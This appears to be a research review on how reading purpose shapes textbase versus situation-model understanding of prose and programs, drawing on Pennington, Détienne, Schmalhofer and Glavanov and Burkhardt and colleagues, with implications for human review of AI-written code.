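# Reading purpose, depth of understanding and the review of AI-written code

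## What a reader can build from a program: wording, textbase and situation model

Program comprehension means working out what a piece of code does, usually for a further task such as repairing, extending or documenting it. Researchers have studied it since the 1970s, partly for economic reasons. Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations in Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, cites an estimate that professional programmers spend more than half their time changing and updating existing programs, most of which someone else wrote. Much of the theory comes from the psychology of how people understand ordinary prose.

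One such job is code review, in which someone reads a proposed code change and decides whether to accept it. When an AI system wrote the change, the review is also an oversight task, meaning any task in which a person checks an AI system's work and can correct or stop it. To notice a flaw before approving the code, the reviewer may need only to follow every line, or may need to know what the program is for and what its numbers stand for. A reader can follow every line without knowing the program's purpose or what its numbers represent.

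### Three levels of understanding a text

Until the early 1980s, most cognitive psychologists thought that understanding a text meant building a memory of the text itself. According to *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998), two books published in 1983 changed that view, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and the other by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch. Both argued that readers also build a representation of what the text describes. Van Dijk and Kintsch's version has three levels, which this sentence from a 1972 experiment illustrates: "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them."

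The surface form is memory of the exact wording, such as "rested" and not "sat", or "them" and not "it". The textbase is the reader's representation of what the text says, arranged the way the text arranges it. Psychologists write it as a list of propositions, small units of meaning that each join a predicate to the things it applies to. Here the list would be roughly REST-ON (turtles, log), FLOAT (log), THREE (turtles), SWIM-BENEATH (fish, turtles). The situation model is the representation of what the text is about, which the reader builds by inference from the text and from prior knowledge. Here it is something like a picture, with the turtles on top, the log under them and the fish below both. The sentence doesn't state that the fish is under the log, but anyone who has pictured the scene knows it.

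In the 1972 experiment, by Bransford, Barclay and Franks, people listened to sentences and later took a recognition test. Those who had heard that turtles were on a log and a fish swam beneath "them" often "recognised" a version in which the fish swam beneath "it", the log. When the original sentence put the turtles beside the log, people rarely made this mistake. Zwaan and Radvansky point out that the wording and the propositions change in the same way in both cases. But the two versions describe the same scene only when the turtles are on the log, so the listeners must have been drawing on a memory of the situation.

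*Discourse Comprehension* (Graesser, Millis and Zwaan, 1997) describes a finer test, which measures each level separately. After reading a text, people judge which sentences appeared in it from a mix of originals, paraphrases, plausible inferences and false statements. Suppose a reader accepts 90% of the originals, 80% of the paraphrases, 50% of the inferences and 10% of the false statements. The gap between originals and paraphrases (10 points) measures the surface form, the gap between paraphrases and inferences (30 points) the textbase, and the gap between inferences and false statements (40 points) the situation model. Measured this way, the surface form fades quickly and the situation model very slowly, with the textbase in between.

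Some researchers do not accept that the textbase exists separately. They think words and syntax serve directly as instructions for building the situation model, with no list of propositions in between. In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson speak of levels for convenience and do not claim that the mind keeps separate stores. The disagreement matters little for studying reviewers, because the distinction is useful as long as a reader may be able to supply one kind of information and not the other.

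### Why one level comes cheaply and the other may not come at all

Kintsch and van Dijk (1978), in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, described how a textbase could form step by step. Working memory is small, so the reader takes in a few propositions at a time and keeps a handful of earlier ones in a short-term buffer. If a new proposition shares an element with one in the buffer, the reader accepts the text as coherent and moves on. For example, SWIM-BENEATH (fish, turtles) connects to REST-ON (turtles, log) because both contain the turtles. If nothing connects, the reader searches back through the earlier text, and if that fails, infers a proposition to bridge the gap. Searching and inferring take effort, but a clearly written text seldom requires much of either. In this sense, Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck can describe the textbase in *An Empirical Study of Novice Program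 Comprehension* as something readers build automatically.

To build a situation model, a reader has to add information that the passage does not state. Kintsch and Rawson give the example of an instructional text on the heart, in which one passage explains that blood flows from the atria down into the ventricles through valves that open one way, like trapdoors. To picture this, the reader has to know already, or remember from earlier in the text, that the heart has two halves, each with an upper and a lower chamber. Without this knowledge, a reader can still repeat the passage and say correctly that it was about valves, but cannot answer a question that requires working out something about how the heart functions.

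So a reader can stop at the textbase, and in that sense the situation model is optional. Zwaan and Radvansky would object to the word "optional", because they think comprehension necessarily involves representing the state of affairs that a text describes. They cite many researchers who equate understanding a text with building a coherent situation model. Part of this disagreement is about the word "comprehension", since neither side denies that people sometimes read and repeat a text without grasping it. The more useful part is about how much effort a situation model takes. Kintsch and Rawson distinguish automatic inferences from controlled ones. Everyone who reads that Fred parked the car and locked the door knows at once that it was the car door. But many people who read that Fred is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Tim won't compare Fred with Tim unless somebody asks. When the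 domain is familiar, relevant knowledge comes to mind automatically and a situation model takes almost no effort. When it is unfamiliar, readers have to search deliberately for whatever relevant knowledge they have, and without that effort they can't use the information.

Readers may also misjudge which level they have reached. Graesser and colleagues describe a study by McNamara and colleagues in which students read versions of a text on the heart that differed in how explicitly they connected the ideas. The explicit version helped students who knew little about the heart on every measure. Students who already knew a lot recalled slightly more of the explicit version but did worse on questions that required reasoning and problem solving. Graesser and colleagues suggest that an explicit text may give knowledgeable readers a false sense that they understand it. Tidy, well-commented code could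 plausibly have the same effect on experienced reviewers, though the study tested students reading prose.

### From prose to programs

Pennington, then at the University of Chicago, proposed treating a program as a text. Among ordinary texts, a program most resembles a set of instructions, because both can be carried out to reach a goal. She compared it to a recipe for spaghetti carbonara, which can be described in four ways. The first lists the goals, which are to make the spaghetti, make the sauce and mix them. The second gives the order of work, from assembling the ingredients and heating the water to grating the cheese and checking the noodles. The third follows a single ingredient, such as the cheese, which comes out of the refrigerator and goes half to the table and half into the egg mixture. The fourth gives the conditions for each action, such as when to heat the bowl. All four are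 true of the same recipe, but a text that makes one of them easy to see tends to obscure the others.

The same goes for code. Pennington divides what a reader can know about a program into two main groups. Her program model, which is the textbase of a program, consists of the single operations and the control flow (the order in which they run). Her domain model, which is the situation model, consists of the goals and the data flow (how values pass through the program and change). Détienne's *What model(s) for program understanding?* sets out the same correspondence with van Dijk and Kintsch's levels.

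The line is drawn there because of where the information appears in the code. An operation usually fills one line, and keywords mark where loops and branches begin. A single line seldom expresses a whole goal. To compute an average, a program sets a total to zero, adds to it inside a loop and divides it after the loop has ended. The reader has to connect these steps from three separate places to recognise the goal.

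Data flow fits less clearly into the situation model than the rest of its group. A patient reader can trace a variable through the code without knowing what it measures, which suggests that data flow belongs in the program model. Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck place it in the situation model because they consider it close to goals, since the purpose of a program is to turn its input into its output. That is reasonable, but a correct answer about data flow is still weaker evidence of a situation model than a correct answer about goals.

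Pennington used the situation model to explain why programmers answered questions about goals and data flow better than questions about control flow only after they had modified the program. She called this explanation speculative, but she was surer that an understanding of goals and data flow is "not constructed quickly or automatically".

### The client-orders program

One of the programs in her research is fifteen lines of COBOL, a business programming language. It takes a list of clients with the quantity each one ordered during the month, works out the average for all clients and the average for the clients who ordered something, and prints the second figure. In Python, with five clients, it looks like this:

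```python
orders = [10, 0, 20, 0, 30]
clients = total = inactive = 0
for quantity in orders:
    clients += 1
    total += quantity
    if quantity == 0:
        inactive += 1
active = clients - inactive
client_avg = total / clients
active_avg = total / active
print("Average order size:", active_avg)
```

After the loop, `clients` is 5, `total` is 60 and `inactive` is 2, so `active` is 3. The average over all clients is 60 / 5 = 12, and the average over ordering clients, which the program prints, is 60 / 3 = 20.

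Pennington tested what readers had built from a program like this by giving professional programmers a fixed time to study it and then asking them yes/no questions, which they answered from memory. Each question was about one kind of information. Her questions for this program, adapted to the Python version, are as follows.

| Kind of information | Question | Answer | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Does `total` start at zero? | Yes | Program model |
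| Control flow | Does the last entry in the list add one to `clients`? | Yes | Program model |
| Data flow | Does the value of `clients` affect `active_avg`? | Yes | Situation model |
| Goals | Does the program compute an average? | Yes | Situation model |
| State | When the program prints, does `quantity` have one particular known value, whatever the list? | No | Neither |

The control-flow question was harder in COBOL. The last record in the COBOL file is only an end marker, numbered 999999, and the program leaves the loop before counting it, so the right answer was no. To see that, a programmer had to have followed the order of reading, testing and counting. The data-flow question requires the reader to connect several lines, because `clients` does not appear in the line that computes `active_avg` and affects it only through `active`. Questions about state concern what must be true at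 a given moment in the run. Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck note that Pennington assigned knowledge of state to neither model.

Guessing gets about half the answers right, so a single answer proves very little, and the evidence comes from the pattern over many questions and several programs. Pennington assumed that when programmers miss more questions of one kind, they have poorer access in memory to that kind of information. She took a quick correct answer to suggest that the programmer had the information ready, and a slow one to suggest that the programmer had to work it out. In a later experiment, she also let programmers explain their answers and used the explanations to correct for guessing.

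The method has at least two weaknesses. A reader could answer the question about goals correctly just by remembering that the COBOL program has a variable called CLIENT-AVG, which takes memory of the wording but no understanding of purpose. The second weakness is in applying the results to reviewing. Pennington's programmers answered without the code in front of them, and she warns that they would not necessarily have made the same errors if they could have looked things up. Reviewers can look things up, but they will do so only for questions that occur to them, and those questions probably depend on what they have already understood.

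### What two readers can say about it

A reader who has only a textbase of the Python program can report that three counters start at zero and that the loop goes through the list one number at a time. Each pass adds one to `clients` and the number itself to `total`, and a zero also adds one to `inactive`. After the loop, the program has a subtraction, two divisions and a print statement. The same reader could run the program by hand on the five orders and correctly get 12 and 20. This understanding would be enough to explain the code to a colleague line by line.

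This reader cannot explain why the program treats zeros differently, or why anyone would want the 20 as well as the 12. A reader with a situation model can, because they know that each number is what one client ordered in the month and that a zero means the client ordered nothing. The 12 is therefore the average over all clients, and the 20 is the average over those who ordered something. The reader with a situation model can also explain why the program needs only one total for both averages. Clients who ordered nothing add nothing to the sum, so the total is 60 for both groups and only the divisor changes.

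The difference shows most clearly in judgements about whether the program is right. The code computes `client_avg` and never uses it again. A reader can't tell from the code alone whether this is a mistake. The problem statement shows that it isn't, because it requires the program to compute both averages but print only one. If the last line printed `client_avg` instead, the program would still run without an error, but it would print 12 under a label that fits either average. Either reader can see that the program will try to divide by zero if no client orders anything in a month, but judging whether such a month can occur takes some knowledge of the business. The code also counts entries in the list, which is the same as counting clients only if no client appears twice.

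In practice the two readers differ less than this suggests. Names like `clients` and `inactive` put domain knowledge into the wording of the code, and almost any programmer knows what an order is. If the program had worse names or a less familiar subject, the reader would have to supply more of that knowledge.

### From purpose to AI-written code

This matters for people who approve code only if three links hold, and each link needs its own evidence.

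Détienne argues that a programmer's reason for reading a program affects whether they build mainly a textbase or mainly a situation model. Her evidence comes from studies of programmers who were documenting, modifying or reusing code, not reviewing it. Reviewing could resemble documenting, where the reader goes through all the code without having to change it, or modifying, where the reader needs to know what the program is meant to achieve.

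How a reviewer represents a program may not predict which flaws they catch. Someone who knows what the 20 is for may still overlook that a program prints the 12, because answering a question about a program's goal is a different act from noticing, unprompted, that the code fails to meet that goal. Reviewers may also be able to catch many flaws without a situation model.

The last link is from human-written code to AI-written code. Pennington took her materials from programs in use at Chicago-area computer installations in the early 1980s, so every line had a human author who could, in principle, have explained it. AI-written code may be easier or harder to understand, and reviewers may read it differently simply because they believe an AI produced it.

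## Reading to remember and reading to act: experiments with ordinary text

Détienne took the idea that purpose affects understanding from psychologists who studied prose. They distinguished broadly between reading to recall, where the reader wants to remember or summarise the text, and reading to do, where the reader wants to use it to carry out a task. A student who has to write an abstract of a chapter reads to recall, while someone following a leaflet to put up a shelf reads to do. Much everyday reading combines the two, but an experimenter can push people towards one purpose by telling them what kind of test to expect.

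The distinction leads to two hypotheses. The first is that people with different purposes spend their time and attention on different parts of a text. The second is that they remember different things afterwards, with reading to recall favouring the textbase and reading to do favouring the situation model. The first could be true without the second. For example, someone who skims half of a manual has read it differently, but may simply end up with a patchier textbase.

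### A programming manual read for two purposes

*Three Components of Understanding a Programmer's Manual* (Schmalhofer and Glavanov, 1986) tested both hypotheses in three experiments, each with 64 University of Colorado students who did not know the programming language LISP. The students studied a 742-word manual on writing LISP data, which consists of atoms (single symbols such as PSY100) and longer expressions built from them. Half expected to write a brief summary of the manual afterwards. The other half, the knowledge group, expected to write LISP expressions and check whether given ones were correct.

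The first experiment measured reading times. The manual appeared on a screen one sentence at a time, and readers could not go back. The summary group took 407 seconds on average (109 words a minute), and the knowledge group took 326 (137 words a minute). The summary group spent the most time per word on the introduction, the outline and the closing summary, and less on the detailed paragraphs. The knowledge group spent the most time per word on the paragraphs that introduced the main LISP concepts. The knowledge group therefore read differently as well as faster, which supports the first hypothesis. However, Schmalhofer and Glavanov left the paragraphs of examples out of this comparison because the long formulas in them would have distorted the times.

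In the second experiment, both groups studied the manual for exactly nine minutes. They then took the same test, judging whether sentences had appeared in the manual word for word. Each test sentence came in one of four versions. The table gives an example of each, with the share of "yes" answers from each group when people had at least five seconds to decide.

| Version | Example | Summary group | Knowledge group |
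|---|---|---|---|
| Original | PSY100 is a legal atom, that concludes with a number. | 72.6% | 76.0% |
| Paraphrase | PSY100 is a legal atom, which ends with a numeral. | 73.2% | 63.6% |
| New meaning, still true of LISP | PSY100 is a legal atom, which begins with a letter. | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| New meaning, false of LISP | PSY.100 is a legal atom, that contains a dot. | 16.5% | 16.1% |

The differences between successive rows measure the surface form, the textbase and the situation model, in that order, as in the four-sentence test that Graesser and colleagues describe.

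Schmalhofer and Glavanov expressed each gap as a d′ score, a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of item apart. For the situation model, the formula is

d′ = z(share of "yes" to true new sentences) − z(share of "yes" to false ones)

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, counted in standard deviations. A score of 0 means that the person treats both kinds of sentence alike. Averaged over people, the textbase scores were 0.84 for the summary group and 0.25 for the knowledge group. The situation-model scores were 1.15 for the summary group and 1.42 for the knowledge group. Purpose had changed the representation in the direction that the second hypothesis predicts.

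People who expected only to write a summary still worked out a good deal about how LISP atoms are built, though. Their situation-model score was at least as high as their textbase score, so reading purpose did not make people form one representation instead of the other.

Unexpectedly, the knowledge group also remembered the exact wording better, with a surface-form score of 0.38 against −0.10. Schmalhofer and Glavanov suspected that this group had studied the example sentences hardest and still had some of them in short-term memory when the test began. In the third experiment they therefore put a fifteen-minute task with an unrelated text between the reading and the test. Memory for wording almost disappeared in both groups, as intended, but the textbase difference was no longer reliable. The knowledge group still reached a higher final score on the situation model. When Schmalhofer and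 Glavanov analysed the second and third experiments together, the interaction between purpose and type of memory was only marginally significant (p < .1). Two experiments therefore support the prediction about the situation model, but only one supports the prediction about the textbase.

That weakens an argument Schmalhofer and Glavanov make later in the paper. They answer a possible objection that there is only one kind of memory for a text, and that the two groups merely stored different propositions, general ones for the summary and specific ones for the LISP task. If that were so, they reply, the knowledge group should have had better textbase memory, because all the test sentences were about specific details, but its textbase memory was worse. This reply works for the second experiment but is much weaker for the third, where the groups did about equally well.

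The false sentences are the study's closest equivalent to flaws in a program. In the second experiment, the two groups accepted them almost equally often (16.5% against 16.1%), and the knowledge group got its higher situation-model score by accepting more of the new sentences that were true. In the third experiment, the knowledge group accepted fewer false sentences by the end of the time allowed (10.6% against 15.0%), but the larger difference was again in the true ones (55.2% against 43.0%). Students with a better situation model, measured this way, were therefore little or no better at rejecting false sentences. However, they were asked whether a sentence had appeared, and might have done differently if asked whether it was correct.

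### Following instructions

Instructions allow a more direct test, because the experimenter can see whether people follow them. In *Reading Procedural Texts*, Mills, Diehl and colleagues (1995) had 48 college students each read one of two procedural texts twice, some to perform the task it described and others to recall the text. Each group did better than the other at what it had read for. The students who read to perform the task also recalled less of the information that mattered little for it. Their reading speed varied more between important and unimportant information, which fits the hypothesis about attention.

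However, the two texts gave different patterns of results. Good performance is also indirect evidence of a situation model, because a person can set an alarm clock by following memorized steps without knowing why they come in that order.

A related experiment by Diehl and Mills, also from 1995, compared people who carried out a procedure while reading with people who only read. Duggan and Payne (2001), in *Interleaving reading and acting while following procedural instructions*, report that those who acted while reading later did the task faster, while those who only read recalled the text better. But Duggan and Payne doubt that improving someone's representation of the text has to weaken their representation of the procedure, or vice versa. If the text and the procedure match closely, someone who remembers either one can reconstruct the other. A trade-off should appear mainly when the text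 contains information that people can't work out from the procedure, or the reverse.

By that reasoning, programs should show a trade-off in some places but not in others. A reader who knows that the client-orders program averages over active clients can infer that it must count them somewhere, but remembering only that the program counts zeros is not enough to infer that a zero is a client who ordered nothing.

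Geiger and Millis (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Reading Goals and Text Structures on Comprehension*, also found an advantage for reading to act. Their participants read procedural and descriptive passages to perform the procedures, to summarise the passages or to answer questions, and those who read to perform understood the most. In a second experiment, people who read to perform understood a procedure better when it was written like a narrative, while people with the other two purposes understood it better as a list. The benefit of a reading purpose can therefore depend on how the text is written.

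### How large and how dependable the effect is

The best-supported finding in this research is that people learn more of what their purpose makes relevant and less of the rest. Klauer pooled 52 comparisons from 23 research reports in which some readers received objectives, directions or questions before an instructional text. Those readers learned more of the material relevant to the goal and less of the other material, and their overall learning improved only slightly. Klauer also found that text length, type of objective and test difficulty seemed to influence the effect.

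*The effect of relevance instructions on reading time and learning* reports experiments in which readers who knew which parts of a text were relevant learned those parts better without reading them more slowly. When the same parts were not relevant, readers spent longer on them and learned less. Reading time is therefore a poor guide to how much someone learns from a text.

*The Role of pre-reading task instructions in reading comprehension* (2026), a systematic review of many kinds of instruction, links instructions about purpose to better memory and understanding, though the benefit depends on the specific task. Combining a purpose with a method, such as taking notes while reading to write an essay, was associated with further benefits. *The effects of reading purpose and working memory capacity* reports that, when reading to study, people with a small working memory used less demanding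 kinds of processing more than people with a large one did.

There is less evidence that purpose changes the kind of representation people form, and not only which facts they retain. Klauer's comparisons sort learning by its relevance to the goal, so they cannot settle the question. Horiba's *Task-induced strategic processing in L2 text comprehension* summarises two studies by Rolf Zwaan that provide some support. Zwaan gave people the same narratives but told some that they were news stories and others that they were literature. Those who expected news built stronger situation models, and those who expected literature remembered more of the surface form. This result is cleaner than those from studies that used instructions, because neither group had a task that singled out particular facts. However, when Horiba had learners of English read a text for expression, for image or for critique,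 they recalled similar amounts of it in all three conditions.

So the effect reliably goes in the same direction when the test matches the reading purpose, but its size depends on the text, the reader and the test. Schmalhofer and Glavanov said that their results held for one particular manual and that other texts and readers still had to be studied.

### When the text is wrong

A reviewer reads code that may contain mistakes, but the manual in Schmalhofer and Glavanov's experiments was correct. Although the knowledge group expected to check LISP expressions later, nobody asked them to look for errors in the manual. Participants in Mills and colleagues' study likewise read to follow the instructions or remember them. In *Validation Processes and Reading Purpose*, van Moort, Koornneef and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier research on reading purpose had looked at how people read and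 learn true information.

In their own experiment, 120 Dutch students read 40 short texts on well-known historical topics. In each text, one sentence appeared in either a true or a false version, for example that France did or did not deliver the Statue of Liberty to the United States. The sentences before it made either the true version or the false one seem likely. Some students read to memorise the texts for a test the next day. The others were only told to read attentively.

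Students slowed down at false sentences, taking 2.77 seconds on average against 2.44 for true ones, which suggests that they noticed a problem. They also slowed down at sentences that clashed with the earlier text. Those who read to study were slightly slower throughout (d = 0.23), but van Moort and colleagues found no evidence that studying made readers more sensitive to either kind of problem. The study group did slow down somewhat more at false sentences, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = .067), so a modest effect is still possible.

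Purpose did affect memory. The study group correctly recognised 80% of the sentences that fitted the earlier text, compared with 70% for the other group. For sentences that clashed with it, the study group scored 70% and the other group 69%. The extra effort of studying seems to have gone into storing information that fitted the earlier text.

Van Moort and colleagues discuss a theory that would explain why purpose had so little influence on detection. On this account, readers notice conflicts with their knowledge routinely and easily, whatever their purpose, and only resolving a conflict depends on motivation. This would help reviewers only when they have the knowledge that a mistake contradicts. The false sentences contradicted facts that nearly all the students knew, and the slowdown was largest in the texts most familiar to them. A mistake in a program often contradicts something that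 only people who know the business would know.

Asking people to evaluate what they read may have more effect than asking them to study it. Van Moort and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Rapp and others, in which people read stories that mixed true and false assertions. Some read for comprehension, while others had to correct or highlight the errors. Those who checked the facts were less influenced by the false assertions when they later judged whether statements were true. Checking facts is closer to a reviewer's task than reading to recall or reading to do, although later judgements only indirectly measure how many errors someone catches while reading.

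## Whether the task changes what programmers build

In 1996, Détienne applied to programs the distinction between reading to recall and reading to do. She argued that documenting another person's program is much like summarising a text. The programmer has to cover the program's content, so they should concentrate on the code itself and build mainly a textbase. Someone who modifies a program, or reuses parts of it in a new one, has to act on what they read, and should therefore build a situation model.

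A fair test of this claim would give the same program to two groups for the same length of time, set them different tasks, and measure both kinds of understanding. Détienne had no such experiment to cite. She interpreted the results of other researchers' studies in terms of reading purpose, though most of those studies were designed to answer other questions. *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension* (Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck, 2002) came much closer to a fair test, but its results fitted the claim in only one of four groups.

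### Pennington's fifteen-line programs

Pennington originally wanted to know how expert programmers organise a program in memory. Some researchers thought experts recognise stock solutions, called plans, such as the usual way to compute an average, and remember a program by what each plan achieves. Others thought experts remember it by its control flow, as sequences, loops and branches.

In her first study, 80 professional programmers each studied eight fifteen-line extracts, including the client-orders program. Half worked in COBOL and half in FORTRAN, another language common at the time. They had three ninety-second periods to study each extract. Their error rates were as follows.

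| Kind of question | Errors |
|---|---|
| Operations | 15% |
| Control flow | 21% |
| Data flow | 28% |
| Program states | 30% |
| Function (the program's goals) | 34% |

Guessing makes the difference look smaller than it is. If half their guesses were right, the programmers knew the answers to about 70% of the questions about operations but only about 32% of those about goals.

Pennington also used a measure that did not depend on these questions. Programmers saw single lines of code and said as quickly as possible whether each had appeared in the extract. For example, the line that sets the order total to zero sometimes followed another line from the same control-flow unit, the opening sequence. At other times it followed a line from the same plan, the one inside the loop that adds each order to the total. On average, programmers recognised lines 105 milliseconds faster when the preceding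 line came from the same control-flow unit. Among the quarter of programmers who understood the extracts best, the difference was 237 milliseconds. If seeing one line helps people recognise others stored near it in memory, the programmers had organised the code by control flow.

The best quarter also did relatively well on questions about goals, so knowing what the program was for had not replaced knowing its control flow. Pennington thought the knowledge of purpose probably came later. The programming language may have mattered too. COBOL programmers had the most trouble with goals, while FORTRAN programmers made more errors on data flow and states, although this difference was not reliable when she treated the questions as a sample.

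Détienne counts this study as reading to recall, because the programmers read in order to answer questions later. That description is only loosely accurate, since Pennington told them to aim for a complete understanding and not to memorise the text. All the programmers had the same purpose, so the results could describe what an experienced programmer takes in during four and a half minutes of reading, whatever the reason for it.

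### Forty-five minutes of study, then a modification

For her second study, Pennington invited back 40 programmers from the top and bottom quarters of the first study. They worked on a 200-line program that tracked the space for cables in a building's design. According to the cover story, the program needed an urgent change, and the colleague who normally maintained it was about to go on holiday. The colleague would return in 45 minutes to explain the change, and the programmers were to study the program until then.

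After the 45 minutes, the programmers typed a summary and answered twenty questions. They did best on questions about control flow, did almost as well on data flow, and made more errors on states and goals. In their summaries, 57% of the statements described procedures and 13% described what the program was meant to achieve.

They then learned that the program had to produce an additional output file and a list of exceptions, and they had 30 minutes to work on the change. On a second set of twenty questions, they made the fewest errors on data flow and goals and did worse on control flow. Pennington writes that the improvement came "at the apparent expense of control flow information".

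This is the main evidence that modifying a program produces a situation model, but the first half of the study complicates it. The programmers knew from the start that they would have to modify the program, but Détienne points out that they at first built the same kind of representation as the programmers in the first study, who expected only questions. Their understanding shifted after they had learned which change to make and worked on it. In Schmalhofer and Glavanov's experiments with prose, by contrast, the students had only been told what sort of test to expect. If Pennington's result is due to purpose, the purpose is a specific one that the reader has begun to pursue, since a general intention to modify the code was not enough.

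The change between Pennington's two tests may not be due to the programmers' purpose. Between the tests they modified the program, but they also spent up to 30 more minutes with it. No group spent those 30 minutes only reading, so the study cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of time. Time is a plausible explanation because, in a 1991 study by Bergantz and Hassell described by Burkhardt and colleagues, experienced programmers studying a Prolog program concentrated first on control flow and data structures and later on goals. Pennington's programmers may also have learned what to look for from the first round of questions, about half of which concerned data flow and goals.

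Pennington concluded that extra time alone could not explain the shift towards data flow and goals after the modification. Half of her programmers had thought aloud while they worked, and the other half had worked silently for the same periods. The shift was larger among those who had thought aloud.

Two further details support her. Thinking aloud made no reliable difference to the pattern of errors after the first 45 minutes, so it did not always draw attention to goals. The two groups also got about the same number of answers right overall, which suggests that thinking aloud changed what the programmers knew more than how much they knew.

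Her reply is still only partial, because both groups modified the program and differed in whether they talked. Comparing them can show the effect of talking while modifying, but not the effect of modifying as opposed to reading. Someone who explains their work to an experimenter has to say why a line is there, and that alone could turn their attention to goals. Extra time is still enough to explain the silent group's results. Pennington ended by suggesting that time and incentive both matter, and she counted talking to an experimenter as an incentive.

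Even after 45 minutes, the stronger half of the programmers missed about 40% of the comprehension questions and the weaker half about 60%, with Pennington's correction for guessing. She did not measure their confidence, but from watching those who thought aloud, she suspected that some were very sure of their understanding.

### What comments reveal about the person who wrote them

Riecken, Koenemann-Belliveau and Robertson (1991) had expert programmers document a program that someone else had written. According to Détienne, the experts wrote nearly twice as many comments about particular instructions as about the program's subject in general. They also put blank lines where the code was already divided, for example between routines.

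Rouet, Deleuze-Dordron and Bisseret sorted comments into types, including paraphrases of the code, explanations of programming rules and explanations of what the code accomplished. Experts wrote explanations most often, then paraphrases, and they commented most on structural points such as the beginning of a loop. The researchers assumed that comments reflect how the writer represents the code. On that assumption, Détienne took both studies to show that documenting a program leads to a textbase.

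That assumption is doubtful, because people write comments for a reader and leave out what they think the reader knows or can find elsewhere. They also tend to put comments in the usual places. A programmer may understand why a company wants the average order of its active clients and still write "loop through the orders" above the loop.

The number of detailed comments is also hard to interpret without a comparison. The Python version of the client-orders program has twelve lines but only about three goals, which are to compute one average, compute the other and print one of them. Someone who understood the program completely and commented on everything in it would write about four detailed comments for every abstract one, so a ratio of two to one is not obviously a sign of a missing situation model. Comments by people who had just modified the same program would be a better comparison,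 but Détienne does not report that comparison.

The results also depend heavily on how the researchers classify comments. The experts in the second study often explained what a piece of code accomplished, which sounds like a statement about goals. Détienne assigns these explanations to the textbase because they concerned very small pieces of code. This is consistent with Pennington's scheme, but a different size cut-off would have given a different result.

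Détienne also limits her claim to programs written by someone else. Rouet and colleagues found that programmers sometimes write documentation as part of designing their own program. In that case, Détienne would not expect their understanding to stop at the textbase.

### Documentation against reuse

Burkhardt and colleagues compared two tasks in one experiment. The participants were 30 professional programmers with experience of object-oriented design and 21 advanced students who were new to it. An object-oriented program is organised into classes, each of which describes one kind of thing, such as a student or a course, and what the program can do with it. The program in the experiment had about 550 lines of C++ in ten classes and managed the staff, students and courses of a small university.

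Everyone studied this program for 35 minutes. One group knew they would have to document it, and the other knew they would have to reuse it. They then answered a first set of 54 yes/no questions and spent 90 minutes on the task. The documentation group added comments for a future maintainer. The reuse group wrote a new program for managing a small library and could reuse any part of the university program. Both groups then answered a second set of questions.

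Some questions tested the program model, for example whether the program sets up the professors before the courses. Others tested the situation model, for example whether a user can create a schedule for the coming semester. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the first and second tests.

| Group | Situation-model questions | Program-model questions |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, experts | 73.7 → 81.8 | 59.9 → 64.3 |
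| Documentation, novices | 67.8 → 69.4 | 57.8 → 65.6 |
| Reuse, experts | 73.1 → 75.5 | 55.6 → 59.7 |
| Reuse, novices | 63.0 → 75.2 | 57.8 → 54.4 |

If Détienne's claim were right, the reuse group should have improved mainly on the situation model and the documentation group mainly on the program model. Only the novices in the reuse group clearly followed this prediction. Their situation-model score rose by 12 points, which was statistically significant, and their program-model score did not rise. The experts in the reuse group showed no difference between the two models. The documentation group improved on both models, and its experts finished with the highest situation-model score. The documentation group also scored higher overall, with 67.9% correct against 64.7%.

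Burkhardt and colleagues conclude that novices can build a good situation model but do so only when a task demands it. By the end, the novices in the reuse group had caught up with the experts in the same group (75.2% against 75.5%). The situation model the experts had built in the first 35 minutes may already have been good enough for the task, so they could use the rest of their time to work on the library program. The documentation group may have done better overall because it could work on the university program the whole time, while the reuse group worked on reuse for only about 50 of the 90 minutes.

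The novices' result is the best evidence for Détienne's claim. Burkhardt and colleagues warn that, as in Pennington's study, they cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of extra time. However, the novices who documented the program had the same 90 minutes and gained less than two points on the situation model. This comparison accounts for time better than Pennington's think-aloud comparison did, because here the two groups had different tasks.

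The evidence is still limited. The reuse group had only ten novices, and they had the lowest situation-model score of any group on the first test, so part of their improvement could be recovery from a poor start. On the second test, they scored about six points higher than the novices who had documented the program.

Reading purpose on its own had no visible benefit. By the first test, the two groups had read the same program for the same time and differed only in the task they expected. The experts had almost identical situation-model scores (73.7% for documentation, 73.1% for reuse), and novices who expected to reuse the program did worse than those who expected to document it. The reuse group had not yet seen the library problem, just as Pennington's programmers had not yet heard what they would have to change. In both experiments, programmers who knew only the general nature of their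 task showed no sign of the situation model it was supposed to produce.

### Documentation as a control condition

Burkhardt and colleagues expected the documentation task to resemble summarising a text. When it did not favour the program model, they treated it as a control condition, resembling neither reading to recall nor reading to do. They did so because experts in the documentation group had better situation models than novices but similar program models. Research on prose finds the same pattern when readers differ in their knowledge of a subject, so documentation appeared to leave people's usual way of reading unchanged.

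This is a reasonable interpretation, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. Nobody in the experiment read the program without a task, so we can't check whether documentation was neutral. If it was, half of Détienne's original claim is wrong, because documenting a program does not steer people towards a textbase. In *Mental Representations Constructed by Experts and Novices in Object-Oriented Program Comprehension* (1997), an earlier report on the same experiment, Burkhardt and colleagues had already described both tasks as strongly dependent on comprehension.

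The comments people wrote support the same conclusion, since experts and novices given the same task wrote very different ones. In C++, a header file usually declares what a class contains and can do, and an implementation file holds the code that does it. The experts wrote about 30 comments each in the header files and 10 in the implementation files, while the novices did the opposite. Within the implementation files, about half of the experts' comments were about whole functions, while about two thirds of the novices' were about individual pieces of code. Burkhardt and colleagues suggest that earlier studies had found more detailed comments because their programs were smaller, and that 550 lines may have been too many for people to form a complete program model.

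### Why the two kinds of question cannot be compared

Over the whole experiment, people answered 73% of the situation-model questions correctly and 59% of the program-model questions. Burkhardt and colleagues had no way of making the two kinds of question equally difficult, so they reject the conclusion that people knew more about what the program was for than about how it worked. That conclusion would reverse Pennington's first result.

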